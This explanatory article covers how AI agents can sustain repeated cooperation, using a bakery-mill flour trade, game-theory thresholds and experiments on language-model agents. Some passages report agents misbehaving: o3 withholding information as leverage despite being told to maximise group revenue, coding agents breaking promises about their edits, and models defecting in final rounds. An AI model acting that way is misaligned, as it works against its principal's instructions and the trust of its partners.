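# Sustaining long-term cooperation between AI agents

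## Repeated dealings between AI agents: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, usually on behalf of a person or company, called its principal. In sustained cooperation, agents deal with each other repeatedly, and each keeps accepting some short-term loss because both do better in the long run. The subject draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on experiments with agents that run on language models. It is part of a field called cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the research agenda that named the field, describes it as the study of problems in which agents look for ways to jointly improve their welfare.

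### A weekly trade

Suppose a chain of bakeries buys flour from a mill every week. One AI agent buys for the bakeries and another sells for the mill. Each Monday, before either can check on the other, the mill's agent ships either full-grade flour or a cheaper blend, and the bakeries' agent either pays the whole invoice or deducts money for spoilage that never happened. Game theorists call honest dealing cooperating, because it costs the agent something and benefits the other side. Shipping the blend or making the false deduction is defecting. The table gives each side's profit for the week in thousands of dollars, with the buyer's first.

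| | Supplier cooperates (full grade) | Supplier defects (cheap blend) |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates (pays in full)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer defects (false deduction)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its four payoffs have standard letters. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 (T, for temptation), and the cooperator gets 0 (S, for sucker's payoff). Each player gets 3 (R, for reward) if both cooperate and 1 (P, for punishment) if both defect.

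If the flour is good, a false deduction gives the buyer 5 instead of 3. If the flour is bad, it gives the buyer 1 instead of 0. Defecting gives the buyer more whatever the supplier does, which makes it the dominant choice, and the same is true for the supplier. So two agents that each reason correctly about a single week end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

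The prisoner's dilemma is the harshest of a family of games called social dilemmas. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) defines a two-player social dilemma as a game in which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (R > P), cooperating alone (R > S) and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S), but players have at least one of two incentives to defect, greed (T − R > 0) or fear (P − S > 0). The flour trade has both, with greed of 2 and fear of 1. The Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, has only fear. A player who is certain that the partner will cooperate does best by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, as is mutual defection. The difficulty is being sure enough of the partner to cooperate.

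Suppose the two agents now trade every Monday. Over any ten weeks of a longer trade, they earn 30 each if both always cooperate and 10 each if both always defect. If the supplier's agent cheats in the first week and the buyer's agent makes deductions every week afterwards, the supplier collects 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14 instead of 30. But if the buyer pays in full no matter what arrives, a supplier that cheats every week collects 50. Repetition therefore discourages cheating only when there is reciprocity, meaning that a partner's cooperation depends on how the other side has behaved. Even then, "always defect" against "always defect" is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, because an agent that began cooperating alone would lose money. Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, and the next section calculates how likely another week of trade must be to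 sustain it.

### How an AI agent plays

A language-model agent takes its turn by reading and writing text. Its prompt gives the principal's instructions, then the rules or payoffs, then a record of earlier rounds. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a move, which ordinary software carries out and adds to the record. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual laboratory version, in which the prompt states the payoffs and the chance that the game ends after each round. One minus that chance is the continuation probability, written δ. Some experiments also include a written plan in the prompt. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), three small open models, Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning and Cogito 14b, received the state of the game and a strategic plan in every round and answered "cooperate" or "defect". Every five rounds,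 the same model drafted a new plan, criticised it and revised it.

In these experiments the model's parameters stay fixed between rounds, so the buyer's agent knows about last month's flour only from the text it receives. If someone trims that record to save money, the agent can neither retaliate for a bad delivery nor forgive one. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many tests treat each decision as isolated. Such tests measure behaviour in the one-week game and should not be read as forecasts for the long one.

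A reinforcement-learning agent instead chooses its move using a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes (say, both sides' moves last week) into a probability for each action. At first the probabilities are more or less arbitrary. The agent plays thousands of rounds, receiving a reward of 5, 3, 1 or 0 in each, and after each batch of rounds an algorithm raises the probability of actions that preceded high total reward. A setting called the discount factor determines how much later rewards count in that total. If it is zero, the agent learns to consider only the current week's reward.

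The partner is often learning too, which can make it unclear whose action produced a good or bad result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the problem of credit assignment. If the buyer's profits rise in week 30, the cause may be honest payment or a chance drift in the supplier's policy. Language-model agents and reinforcement learners also overlap, because developers use reinforcement learning to train language models. The practical difference is that a deployed language-model agent typically adapts by reading its record, while a reinforcement learner adapts by changing its parameters.

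In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024) argue that game theory will supply the tools for analysing advanced AI agents, but that these agents differ in some ways from the players the theory was developed to analyse. One difference, already seen in experiments, is that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices, whereas textbook players choose independently. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

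### Unwilling, unable or uncoordinated

Cooperation between agents can fail because of unwillingness, inability or poor coordination. Suppose a bakery's flour arrives below grade. The supplier's agent may have chosen a cheap blend, or it may have tried to send the right flour and misread the stock list. Or both agents may have done what they thought the contract required, but understood "grade one" differently. The bakery would receive the same flour in all three cases and would probably say that cooperation had failed, but a penalty clause helps only with unwillingness. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' objectives. They call it conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and they treat incompetence separately.

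*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment that separates unwillingness to cooperate from inability. Ten copies of one model played 20 rounds. Each agent held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks open. Each task needed four pieces, most of them held by other agents. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept a copy. A public directory showed who held what, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. The setup was deliberately not a social dilemma, since an agent gained nothing by withholding information. A simple scripted policy of asking for every needed piece, answering every request and submitting immediately completed 204 tasks.

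The researchers then automated asking and answering, one at a time. A shortfall when asking is automated suggests that the agents do not share, while a shortfall when answering is automated suggests that they cannot ask properly or finish the job. The table shows the tasks completed by six of the eight models, as a percentage of the scripted policy's total.

| Model | Nothing automated | Asking automated | Answering automated |
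|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work almost perfectly once it had the necessary information, but it did not pass information on. Consistent with this, 39.3% of its private notes explicitly discussed withholding or leverage, compared with none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's, and in one note o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini-2.5-Flash shared information readily but performed poorly on its own tasks.

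The o3-mini results are harder to explain as unwillingness to share. When agents made their own requests, the model answered 94.6% of those it received and reached half the ceiling, but it did far worse when the system made requests automatically on every agent's behalf. Merely refusing to share should not cause that drop. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed the model, which would make the problem inability.

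The most effective remedy also varied by model, though it didn't always match the diagnosis. A small bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled o3's output but raised GPT-4.1-mini's by only 20%. Spelling out the three-step policy in the instructions raised GPT-4.1-mini's output by 64%. But GPT-5-mini, which was apparently unwilling, gained more from the explicit instructions (99%) than from the bonus (75%). Some of what looks like refusal may be uncertainty about what the instructions ask for. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method will stay useful longer than these scores.

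If agents are able to do a task and have no reason to hold back but still fail, the remaining explanation is poor coordination. The clearest example is in *When Agents Coordinate*, where Destefanis and Aste (2026) split an eight-step invoice calculation among eight agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, one step each. All ten runs failed over whether to round at every step or once at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never agreed. The decision fell between two agents' steps, so no agent was responsible for it.

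*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents two compatible features to build in overlapping parts of the same software. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. The agents could message each other freely, which reduced clashes between their edits but did not raise the success rate. Messages were vague or came too late, and agents broke promises about who would change what and were wrong about what their partners were doing.

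Later work has narrowed that gap. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents propose working rules after repeated friction and used software to enforce the rules they adopted. On a subset of 47 CooperBench pairs, two agents under this system solved 28 and a single agent solved 26. That difference is too small to show that the pair is better, but the pair's score is far above half the single agent's. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs as broken, which makes the original success rates less trustworthy than the gap between them. Newer models alone have not solved the problem. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a bomb-defusal game that splits the necessary information among three players, teams of GPT-5.6-Luna agents succeeded in 50.0% of episodes, while a single agent with all the information succeeded in 92.4%.

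### Why the question is practical now

Agents with different owners already trade. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in its San Francisco office in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Each agent got its instructions from a short interview with the employee it represented, then traded without human approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the actual goods. In parallel runs with simulated sales, agents on the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 got better prices than agents on Claude Haiku 4.5. For example, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle for $38. People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice, which suggests that principals may not spot a bad trading relationship by themselves.

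Project Deal lasted a week and consisted mostly of one-off sales, so it shows that agents can trade but gives little evidence of whether they can maintain a trading relationship. But recurring commerce is arriving too. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts and process purchase orders, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), so the flour example is close to ordinary business. In October 2026 Walmart announced that customers' AI agents could shop with it, either with the customer's approval for each purchase or without it up to a spending limit, as reported in The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Amazon, by contrast, is blocking outside agents.

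Anthropic's researchers find that current agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and answer, but struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. Human traders rely on reputations, courts and colleagues who remember past dealings, but the researchers observe that agents have no equivalent yet.

### What a lasting relationship requires

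The bakery and the mill will still be trading in two years only if honest dealing earns each of them more over the whole period than cheating would, even in weeks when cheating would earn more on the day. Whether it does depends on the payoffs, how long the trade is likely to last, and how much weight each agent gives to later weeks.

The relationship also has to survive errors. A faulty scale or a misread invoice looks like a betrayal to the other agent, and two agents that immediately punish every apparent betrayal can spend months punishing each other for an accident. But an agent that overlooks everything risks the 50-to-nothing result above. Agents need a response between these extremes that distinguishes accident from intent well enough, and a way to return to normal trade afterwards.

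The trade will eventually end, perhaps because the mill closes or replaces its agent, or because the bakery finds better flour elsewhere. Disengagement, a party's ending of a cooperative relationship, can be orderly, with open orders settled and the next supplier in place, or abrupt, as when the mill's agent stops responding one Monday morning while forty shops are waiting for bread.

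## When a short-term cost is worth paying

A mill's agent that ships full-grade flour to an honest buyer gives up 2 this week, because it earns 3 when it could have earned 5. Whether that is worth doing depends on how the buyer will respond and how likely the two are to trade again. The easiest case to calculate is a buyer that plays grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the partner defects once, then defecting in every later round.

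### The price of one defection

With a continuation probability of δ, next week's profit counts for δ times its face value, the following week's for δ² times, and so on. If both agents play grim trigger, neither cheats and each can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If the supplier cheats now, it collects T once. The buyer defects from then on, the supplier's best reply is to defect as well, and each later week brings only P. The supplier can expect

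T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Honest dealing is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the flour trade, the minimum continuation probability is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A supplier that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later week, so honesty is worthwhile if the agents can expect at least one more week of trade on average. A continuation probability of 0.5 gives an average of exactly one more week.

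At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 3/0.1 = 30 and cheating is worth 5 + 0.9/0.1 = 14. These match the ten-week totals in the previous section because a trade with δ = 0.9 lasts ten weeks on average. At δ = 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so the supplier does better by cheating.

The supplier also cannot do better by planning to cheat later, since it will face the same calculation every week for as long as the trade lasts. The buyer's threat is believable because once both sides are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. Above the threshold, two grim-trigger players are therefore in a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by deviating after any history of play.

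The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a breakdown left each side with 2 a week instead of 1, the threat of a breakdown would be weaker and the threshold would rise to two-thirds. Impatience lowers δ, as does a higher chance that the trade will end. An agent that values next week's money at 90% of this week's, in a trade with a 90% chance of continuing, should use δ = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Grim trigger punishes any defection with permanent defection, the harshest punishment in this game, so if it cannot sustain full cooperation, no other strategy can. This makes it a good benchmark, but it is impractical for a business because one misread invoice would end cooperation permanently. Strategies that tolerate errors work only if both sides are a little more patient.

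### A known last week

Now suppose both agents know that the trade will stop after week ten. Both defect in week ten because there are no later trades to protect. In week nine, both can foresee this and know that honesty now won't change it, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it leaves each agent with 10 instead of 30.

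With a constant 90% chance of another week, the trade also lasts ten weeks on average, but it has no known last week from which to reason backward. An agent that has already traded for nine weeks can expect as much future trade as it could at the start. Uncertainty helps only if the trade's length has no upper limit. If either side may cancel in any week but the contract certainly expires in week 52, both will defect in week 52 if they reach it, and the same backward reasoning then rules out cooperation in every earlier week.

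The argument holds only if each player reasons all the way back to the start and is sure that the other does too. *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) cites theory going back to 1982 in which even tiny differences in what players want can change the outcome of a long game with a known end. If there is a small chance that the buyer will genuinely return good treatment, a selfish supplier may do best to behave well for most of the contract and cheat near the end.

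In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that people cooperated significantly more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a random ending than in those with a fixed number of rounds, even when the expected length was the same. The evidence from other games is less uniform. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) describe one study of contributions to a shared fund in which a random ending did not raise contributions overall. But contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when people knew which round was last, and they treat such a late collapse as typical of games with a fixed end.

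### Too many equilibria

Grim trigger shows that honest trade can be an equilibrium. The folk theorem is a more general result. If players are patient enough, any feasible and individually rational payoffs can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes would produce them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the flour trade, a player can guarantee itself 1 a week by always defecting.

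Many of these equilibria are unattractive. Suppose the mill repeatedly ships good flour for two weeks and the cheap blend in the third, while the bakery always pays in full. The mill averages about 3.7 a week and the bakery averages 2. If both sides will defect forever after any departure from this pattern, then at δ = 0.9 the bakery does better to accept the pattern, because 2 a week is more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

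The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't predict whether two particular agents will reach it. Jean Tirole, quoted in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Economists have often dealt with this by assuming that players will settle on an equilibrium that is good for both. The experiments in the survey contradict that assumption, partly because players cannot be sure what strategy the other is using.

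### When the partner may be a defector

The 0.5 threshold assumes that the partner plays grim trigger. It does not depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, because two grim-trigger players always cooperate with each other. S does matter with a new trading partner, because that partner might be a defector.

Suppose the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect every week. Our agent must choose between the same two strategies. Its expected totals are as follows.

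| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| **Agent always defects** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

With even odds, grim trigger is the better choice if its row has the larger sum. The terms in δP/(1 − δ) cancel, which leaves (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, or

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

For the flour trade, this is (5 + 1 − 3 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.6. A strategy is risk dominant if it is the best reply to a partner that is equally likely to play either of the two strategies. Cooperation is therefore risk dominant here when δ is at least 0.6.

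Even odds are only a convention. For any δ, the same table gives the minimum chance that the partner is a cooperator for cooperation to be worth trying. At δ = 0.9, trying to cooperate gains 16 if the partner is a cooperator (30 instead of 14) and loses 1 if it is a defector (9 instead of 10), so it is worth trying if the chance of a cooperator is at least 1 in 17.

| Continuation probability | Expected weeks of trade | Gain if partner cooperates | Loss if partner defects | Chance of a cooperator needed |
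|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 | 1 | 6% |

These figures look encouraging because being cheated does little harm in this example. Suppose bad flour ruined a whole batch of bread, making S −15 instead of 0, and an honest mill risked as much from a false deduction. The grim-trigger threshold would still be 0.5, but the even-odds threshold would rise to 0.9.

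### How well the thresholds predict people

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. Each person played several repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. The table shows how many people cooperated in the opening round. Each threshold divides the same data differently.

| | 1st game | 7th game | 15th game |
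|---|---|---|---|
| Below the grim-trigger threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| At or above it | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Below the even-odds threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| At or above it | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Below the grim-trigger threshold, cooperation mostly disappears once people know the game. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier experiment by the same two economists, found this too, and they concluded that cooperation survives experience only where it can be an equilibrium. Yet when δ was high enough to make cooperation an equilibrium but too low to make it risk dominant, people cooperated about as often as they do in games played only once. Cooperation was very low in one experiment with δ = 0.75 and payoffs in the same proportions as the ruined-bread case.

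The even-odds threshold predicts cooperation better, but meeting it does not guarantee cooperation either. Three of the combinations had δ = 0.875 and met both thresholds. By the seventh game, 86% of people opened by cooperating in one of them, but only 30% and 35% in the other two. The confidence calculation helps explain the gap. In the 86% case, cooperating was worthwhile if the partner had at least about a 5% chance of being a cooperator, while the other two required roughly 29% and 35%. Cooperation seems to become common when it is worthwhile even for a player who is fairly pessimistic about the partner, and barely meeting either threshold is not enough.

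People's beliefs about their partners come largely from earlier partners. Someone whose last partner opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating, even though that game was usually with somebody else. People also need practice before the continuation probability (δ) affects them much. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 adds 13 percentage points to cooperation in a person's first repeated game and 61 points by the fifteenth.

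Reducing the choice to grim trigger or constant defection is a reasonable simplification. Those two strategies and tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, accounted for most play in 15 of 17 settings where researchers identified people's strategies. All of this evidence concerns human players. The next section considers whether language models act on the same incentives.

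### Starting small

An agent that lacks confidence in a partner can try to reduce the confidence it needs, usually by starting with a small order and placing larger ones as the partner proves reliable.

In the ruined-bread case at δ = 0.9, suppose that trade stops for good as soon as anyone cheats, and both sides earn nothing from then on. The bakery's agent has never dealt with this mill, which may be honest for as long as the bakery is or may cheat on the first delivery. If the bakery starts with a full order, it can expect 30 from an honest mill and −15 from a cheat, so it should trade only if the chance of honesty is at least one in three. It could instead build up to a full order in three steps.

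| Week | Size of order | Profit if the mill is honest | Result if the mill cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.2 | −6 |
| 3 onwards | 100% | 3 | −15 |

If the mill is honest, the bakery now expects a profit of 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.81 × 30, or about 25.7. If the mill cheats, the bakery loses 1.5. Trade is therefore worth trying if the chance of honesty is above about 5.5%. Starting small reduces profit by 4.3 if the mill is honest and saves 13.5 if it cheats, so it is the better plan unless the bakery is already more than about 76% sure the mill is honest.

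This assumes that a dishonest mill cheats on the first delivery, but a cleverer one would wait for the full order. If the mill behaves for two weeks and cheats in the third, the bakery expects to lose about 10.8, which cancels most of the benefit. Whether the mill waits depends on its patience and on how steeply the orders rise. Cheating on an order of size x brings it 5x now. Waiting one more week brings 3x now and 5y next week, where y is the size of the next order. A mill that gives next week a weight of δ will cheat immediately only if y/x is no more than 2/(5δ). When the order quadruples after the first week, only mills with δ of 0.1 or less will cheat on the first delivery. To expose a mill with δ = 0.3 on the first delivery, the bakery could raise its orders by no more than a third at a time, so even an honest mill would have to go through about eight increases instead of two.

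Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, analysed a much more general version of the problem. Two partners, each unsure whether the other is trustworthy, jointly set the stakes of their relationship over time and separately decide when to cooperate or betray. Watson showed that the only equilibrium that meets a strict condition on renegotiation is one in which they start small. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, looks for the most efficient equilibria. The stakes in these generally start low and grow, and untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. Two trustworthy partners can establish cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at first. The same is true in the bakery example, because a smaller first order always requires less confidence.

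Biologists call a similar strategy "raising the stakes". An individual invests a little in a stranger and invests more only if the stranger matches it. According to *Monk parakeets 'test the waters' when forming new relationships*, vampire bats that have just met groom each other before they begin sharing food, which is a bigger sacrifice. People escalate in much the same way. *The development of cooperative relationships* describes an experiment in which people chose how much money to give a partner and the experimenters doubled every gift. Donations rose over successive rounds, and people closely matched changes in what their partners gave.

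Andreoni and colleagues measured how steeply stakes should rise in a game where selfish players should never cooperate. Pairs of strangers played a prisoner's dilemma exactly twice, with a fixed total stake split between the two rounds. In some sessions a computer chose the split, and in others the players did. Pairs earned the most when about 60% to 67% of the total was held back for the second round. With a small first round, players risked little to find out whether their partner was cooperative, but too large a second round tempted people to cooperate once and then cheat, like the patient mill above. Players who set the stakes themselves moved towards this split as they gained experience. They also earned more from it than players who were assigned the same split by the computer. This may be because choosing a small start signals that a player understands the problem, although players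 weren't told whose choice the computer had used.

A trial period works less well when agents can leave their partners, because an agent that cheats can take the profit and start again with someone new.

### Populations that share an adviser

So far each buyer and seller has decided alone. But if thousands of bakeries follow one language model's advice, its provider is in effect playing for all of them. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens to the folk theorem in that case.

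In this model, a few providers each advise a large population of clients. In every round, clients are randomly assigned to many simultaneous copies of the same game, and each client follows its provider's recommendation. Each provider tries to maximise its own clients' total payoff and knows what share of the clients in each role the other providers advise.

In a single round, shared advice makes a difference only when some provider advises more than one role, such as both buyers and suppliers. Shaki and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which one provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and another advises the remaining 10%. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them all to cooperate. The small provider tells its clients to defect, because most of them will meet cooperators. With the flour payoffs, the large provider's clients would average 2.7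 and the small provider's 4.6, so the provider responsible for the cooperation does worse than its rival.

When the game is repeated, the large provider can punish a deviation in later rounds if it can work out who deviated. After each round, a provider sees the moves in its own clients' games but not who advised the other side. Because the populations are so large, it can use these moves to calculate what fraction of all buyers made false deductions. If the fraction is 1% too high, every provider knows that somebody has deviated, but with three or more providers, nobody can tell who.

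Shaki and colleagues solve this by having the providers take turns under review. Suppose all buyers are meant to pay in full and the provider under review, A, advises 30% of them. At random moments that only A knows in advance, A runs a test by telling all its buyers to make deductions. If another provider is cheating during a test, more than 30% of buyers will make deductions, which A could not have caused alone. The others then clear A and begin reviewing the next provider. But if the fraction stays within 30% and deductions occur in many more rounds than the tests would explain, the others blame A and punish it for a fixed number of rounds. A provider that cheats often enough to profit will eventually cheat during another provider's test, so the review will keep moving until it reaches the cheater.

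This scheme yields a folk theorem for providers. If the providers are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The result is approximate, in that payoffs come as close as one likes to the target and no provider can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. It is also weaker than the grim-trigger result in one respect, because it does not guarantee that the other providers would still want to carry out a punishment when the time came.

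The theorem has the same limit as the original, because providers could sustain mutual defection between their clients as well as honest trade. It also relies on the strong assumptions that clients follow advice faithfully, that the game stays the same from round to round, and that providers know each other's shares, or at least the probabilities behind them. Shaki and colleagues present the model as a look ahead and do not claim that current providers behave this way. They defend the assumption of obedience by citing studies in which people often follow AI advice against their own judgment, and they add that many clients may be simple software agents. The assumption that clients stay with their provider is harder to defend. A bakery whose adviser keeps telling it to accept losses for the sake of the adviser's other clients has a reason to switch, and a provider that wants to keep its clients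 would have to account for that.

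## How much weight language-model agents give the future

A language-model agent may ignore the continuation probability in its prompt. In the flour trade, an agent that used the number correctly would cooperate with a grim-trigger partner only at or above the 0.5 threshold. Researchers can test whether an agent does this by changing the number and leaving the rest of the prompt alone.

### Changing the chance of another round

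In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used the flour payoffs but called the two moves L and R and never mentioned a dilemma. They asked each model 50 times for its opening move, and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The answers form a complete strategy for a player that remembers one round. The table shows how many of the 50 opening moves were cooperative, and what each model did in the last round of separate games that it knew would last ten rounds.

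| Model | Single encounter | "Several rounds" | 1% chance of ending | 50% chance of ending | Round 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Cooperates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 41 | 49 | 10 or 23 | Cooperates |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Cooperates |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 49 | Defects |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Cooperates |

Every model except Llama responded to whether there would be future rounds, but the expected number of rounds mattered much less. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same rule at every stopping probability, cooperating unless its partner had exploited it in the previous round. A mill that shipped the cheap blend every week to a buyer with this rule would earn 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That is worth about 7.3 at δ = 0.5, compared with 6 for honest dealing, and about 31 at δ = 0.9, compared with 30. The rule is therefore nearly safe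 in a long relationship but leaves the buyer open to exploitation in a short one.

GPT-5 also kept opening with cooperation, but it was less likely to stop exploiting a partner when the game was more likely to end. After a round in which it had defected while its partner cooperated, it returned to cooperation in 43 of 50 trials when the chance of ending was 1%, but in only 9 of 50 when the chance was 50%.

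Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model whose opening move changed much. (The paper gives two different counts for it at 50%, both far below 49.) Yet after a round of mutual cooperation, Gemini cooperated in 44 of 50 trials at the same 50%. An impatient player should defect at both points, since it faces the same calculation every week, whereas a player that distrusts strangers should hesitate only at the start, because mutual cooperation is evidence about the partner. Gemini's pattern looks more like distrust, which is reasonable at δ = 0.5, since cooperating is worthwhile at that value only if the partner is certain to be a cooperator.

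δ stayed at or above the 0.5 threshold at all of these stopping probabilities, so the models that always opened with cooperation made no clear mistake. Adjusting to the horizon also did not guarantee good play. Pal and colleagues found that Gemini's and GPT-5's strategies were not Nash equilibria at any stated stopping probability, while Llama's strategy, which hardly changed, was an equilibrium at every one.

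They also varied the payoffs. Mutual cooperation paid 10, cooperating with a defector paid 0, and defecting always added x to a player's own payoff. Under grim trigger, cooperation needs a continuation probability of at least x/10, or 0.9 at x = 9. The prompt gave the game's length only as "several rounds". Gemini opened with cooperation in 46 of 50 trials at x = 1 and in 5 of 50 at x = 9. Claude's strategy was the same from x = 0 to x = 9, although at x = 9 mutual cooperation paid only 1 more than mutual defection.

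*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports on play below the threshold. Its tournaments mixed language models with ten fixed strategies, such as tit for tat, and gave the higher scorers more copies in the next phase.

| Chance of ending | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

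At δ = 0.25, defection is the right choice. Gemini switched to it almost completely and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than before and had disappeared by the third phase.

The models explained every move in writing, and two other language models classified a random tenth of the almost 32,000 rationales. In the 75% tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 classified rationales mentioned the horizon, compared with 3 of GPT-4o-mini's 10. Mentioning the horizon did not always lead a model to defect. In one rationale, GPT-4o-mini cited the 75% chance of ending but cooperated anyway because this might build trust.

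A mistake by Gemini suggests that its written reasoning determines its moves, though one case can't prove it. In the one classified rationale where Gemini mentioned the 75% chance of the match ending after each round and still cooperated, it had calculated an average match length of four rounds instead of 1.33. Four rounds would have justified cooperating. The 25% tournament fits the same explanation, since Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the classified cases that mentioned the horizon and 82% of those that didn't. Each of these tournaments was run only once, and the models were small even for 2025.

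### When the last round is known

A known last round is an easier test, because an agent doesn't need to work through the full chain of backward induction to see that defecting there scores higher. Pal and colleagues had every pair of their five models play ten rounds, once after telling them the exact length and once after telling them only that there would be "at least" ten. All five models cooperated throughout when the length was open. When they knew the length, GPT-5 defected only in the final round of each of its games, and the other four still cooperated to the end.

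This is odd for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, because both always defected when the prompt ruled out any further interaction, and there is no further interaction after round ten of ten. If a bakery supplier's agent stays honest through the last delivery only because it has not noticed that the delivery is the last, a more capable replacement may cheat.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large drifted towards defection at the end of ten-round games. GPT-4o cooperated to the end in the other study, so its last-round behaviour probably depends on the wording and the game as well as on the model.

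In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) estimated how much weight an agent put on its partner's profit in each round. Two agents running on Gemini Pro each chose a quantity, and each unit earned 15 minus the total of both quantities. Two selfish players would each choose 5 and earn 25. If both choose 3.75, each earns about 28, but either could then earn more by raising its quantity. The estimated weight is the one that would make the agent's choice optimal, where 0 means pure self-interest and 1 means caring equally about both profits.

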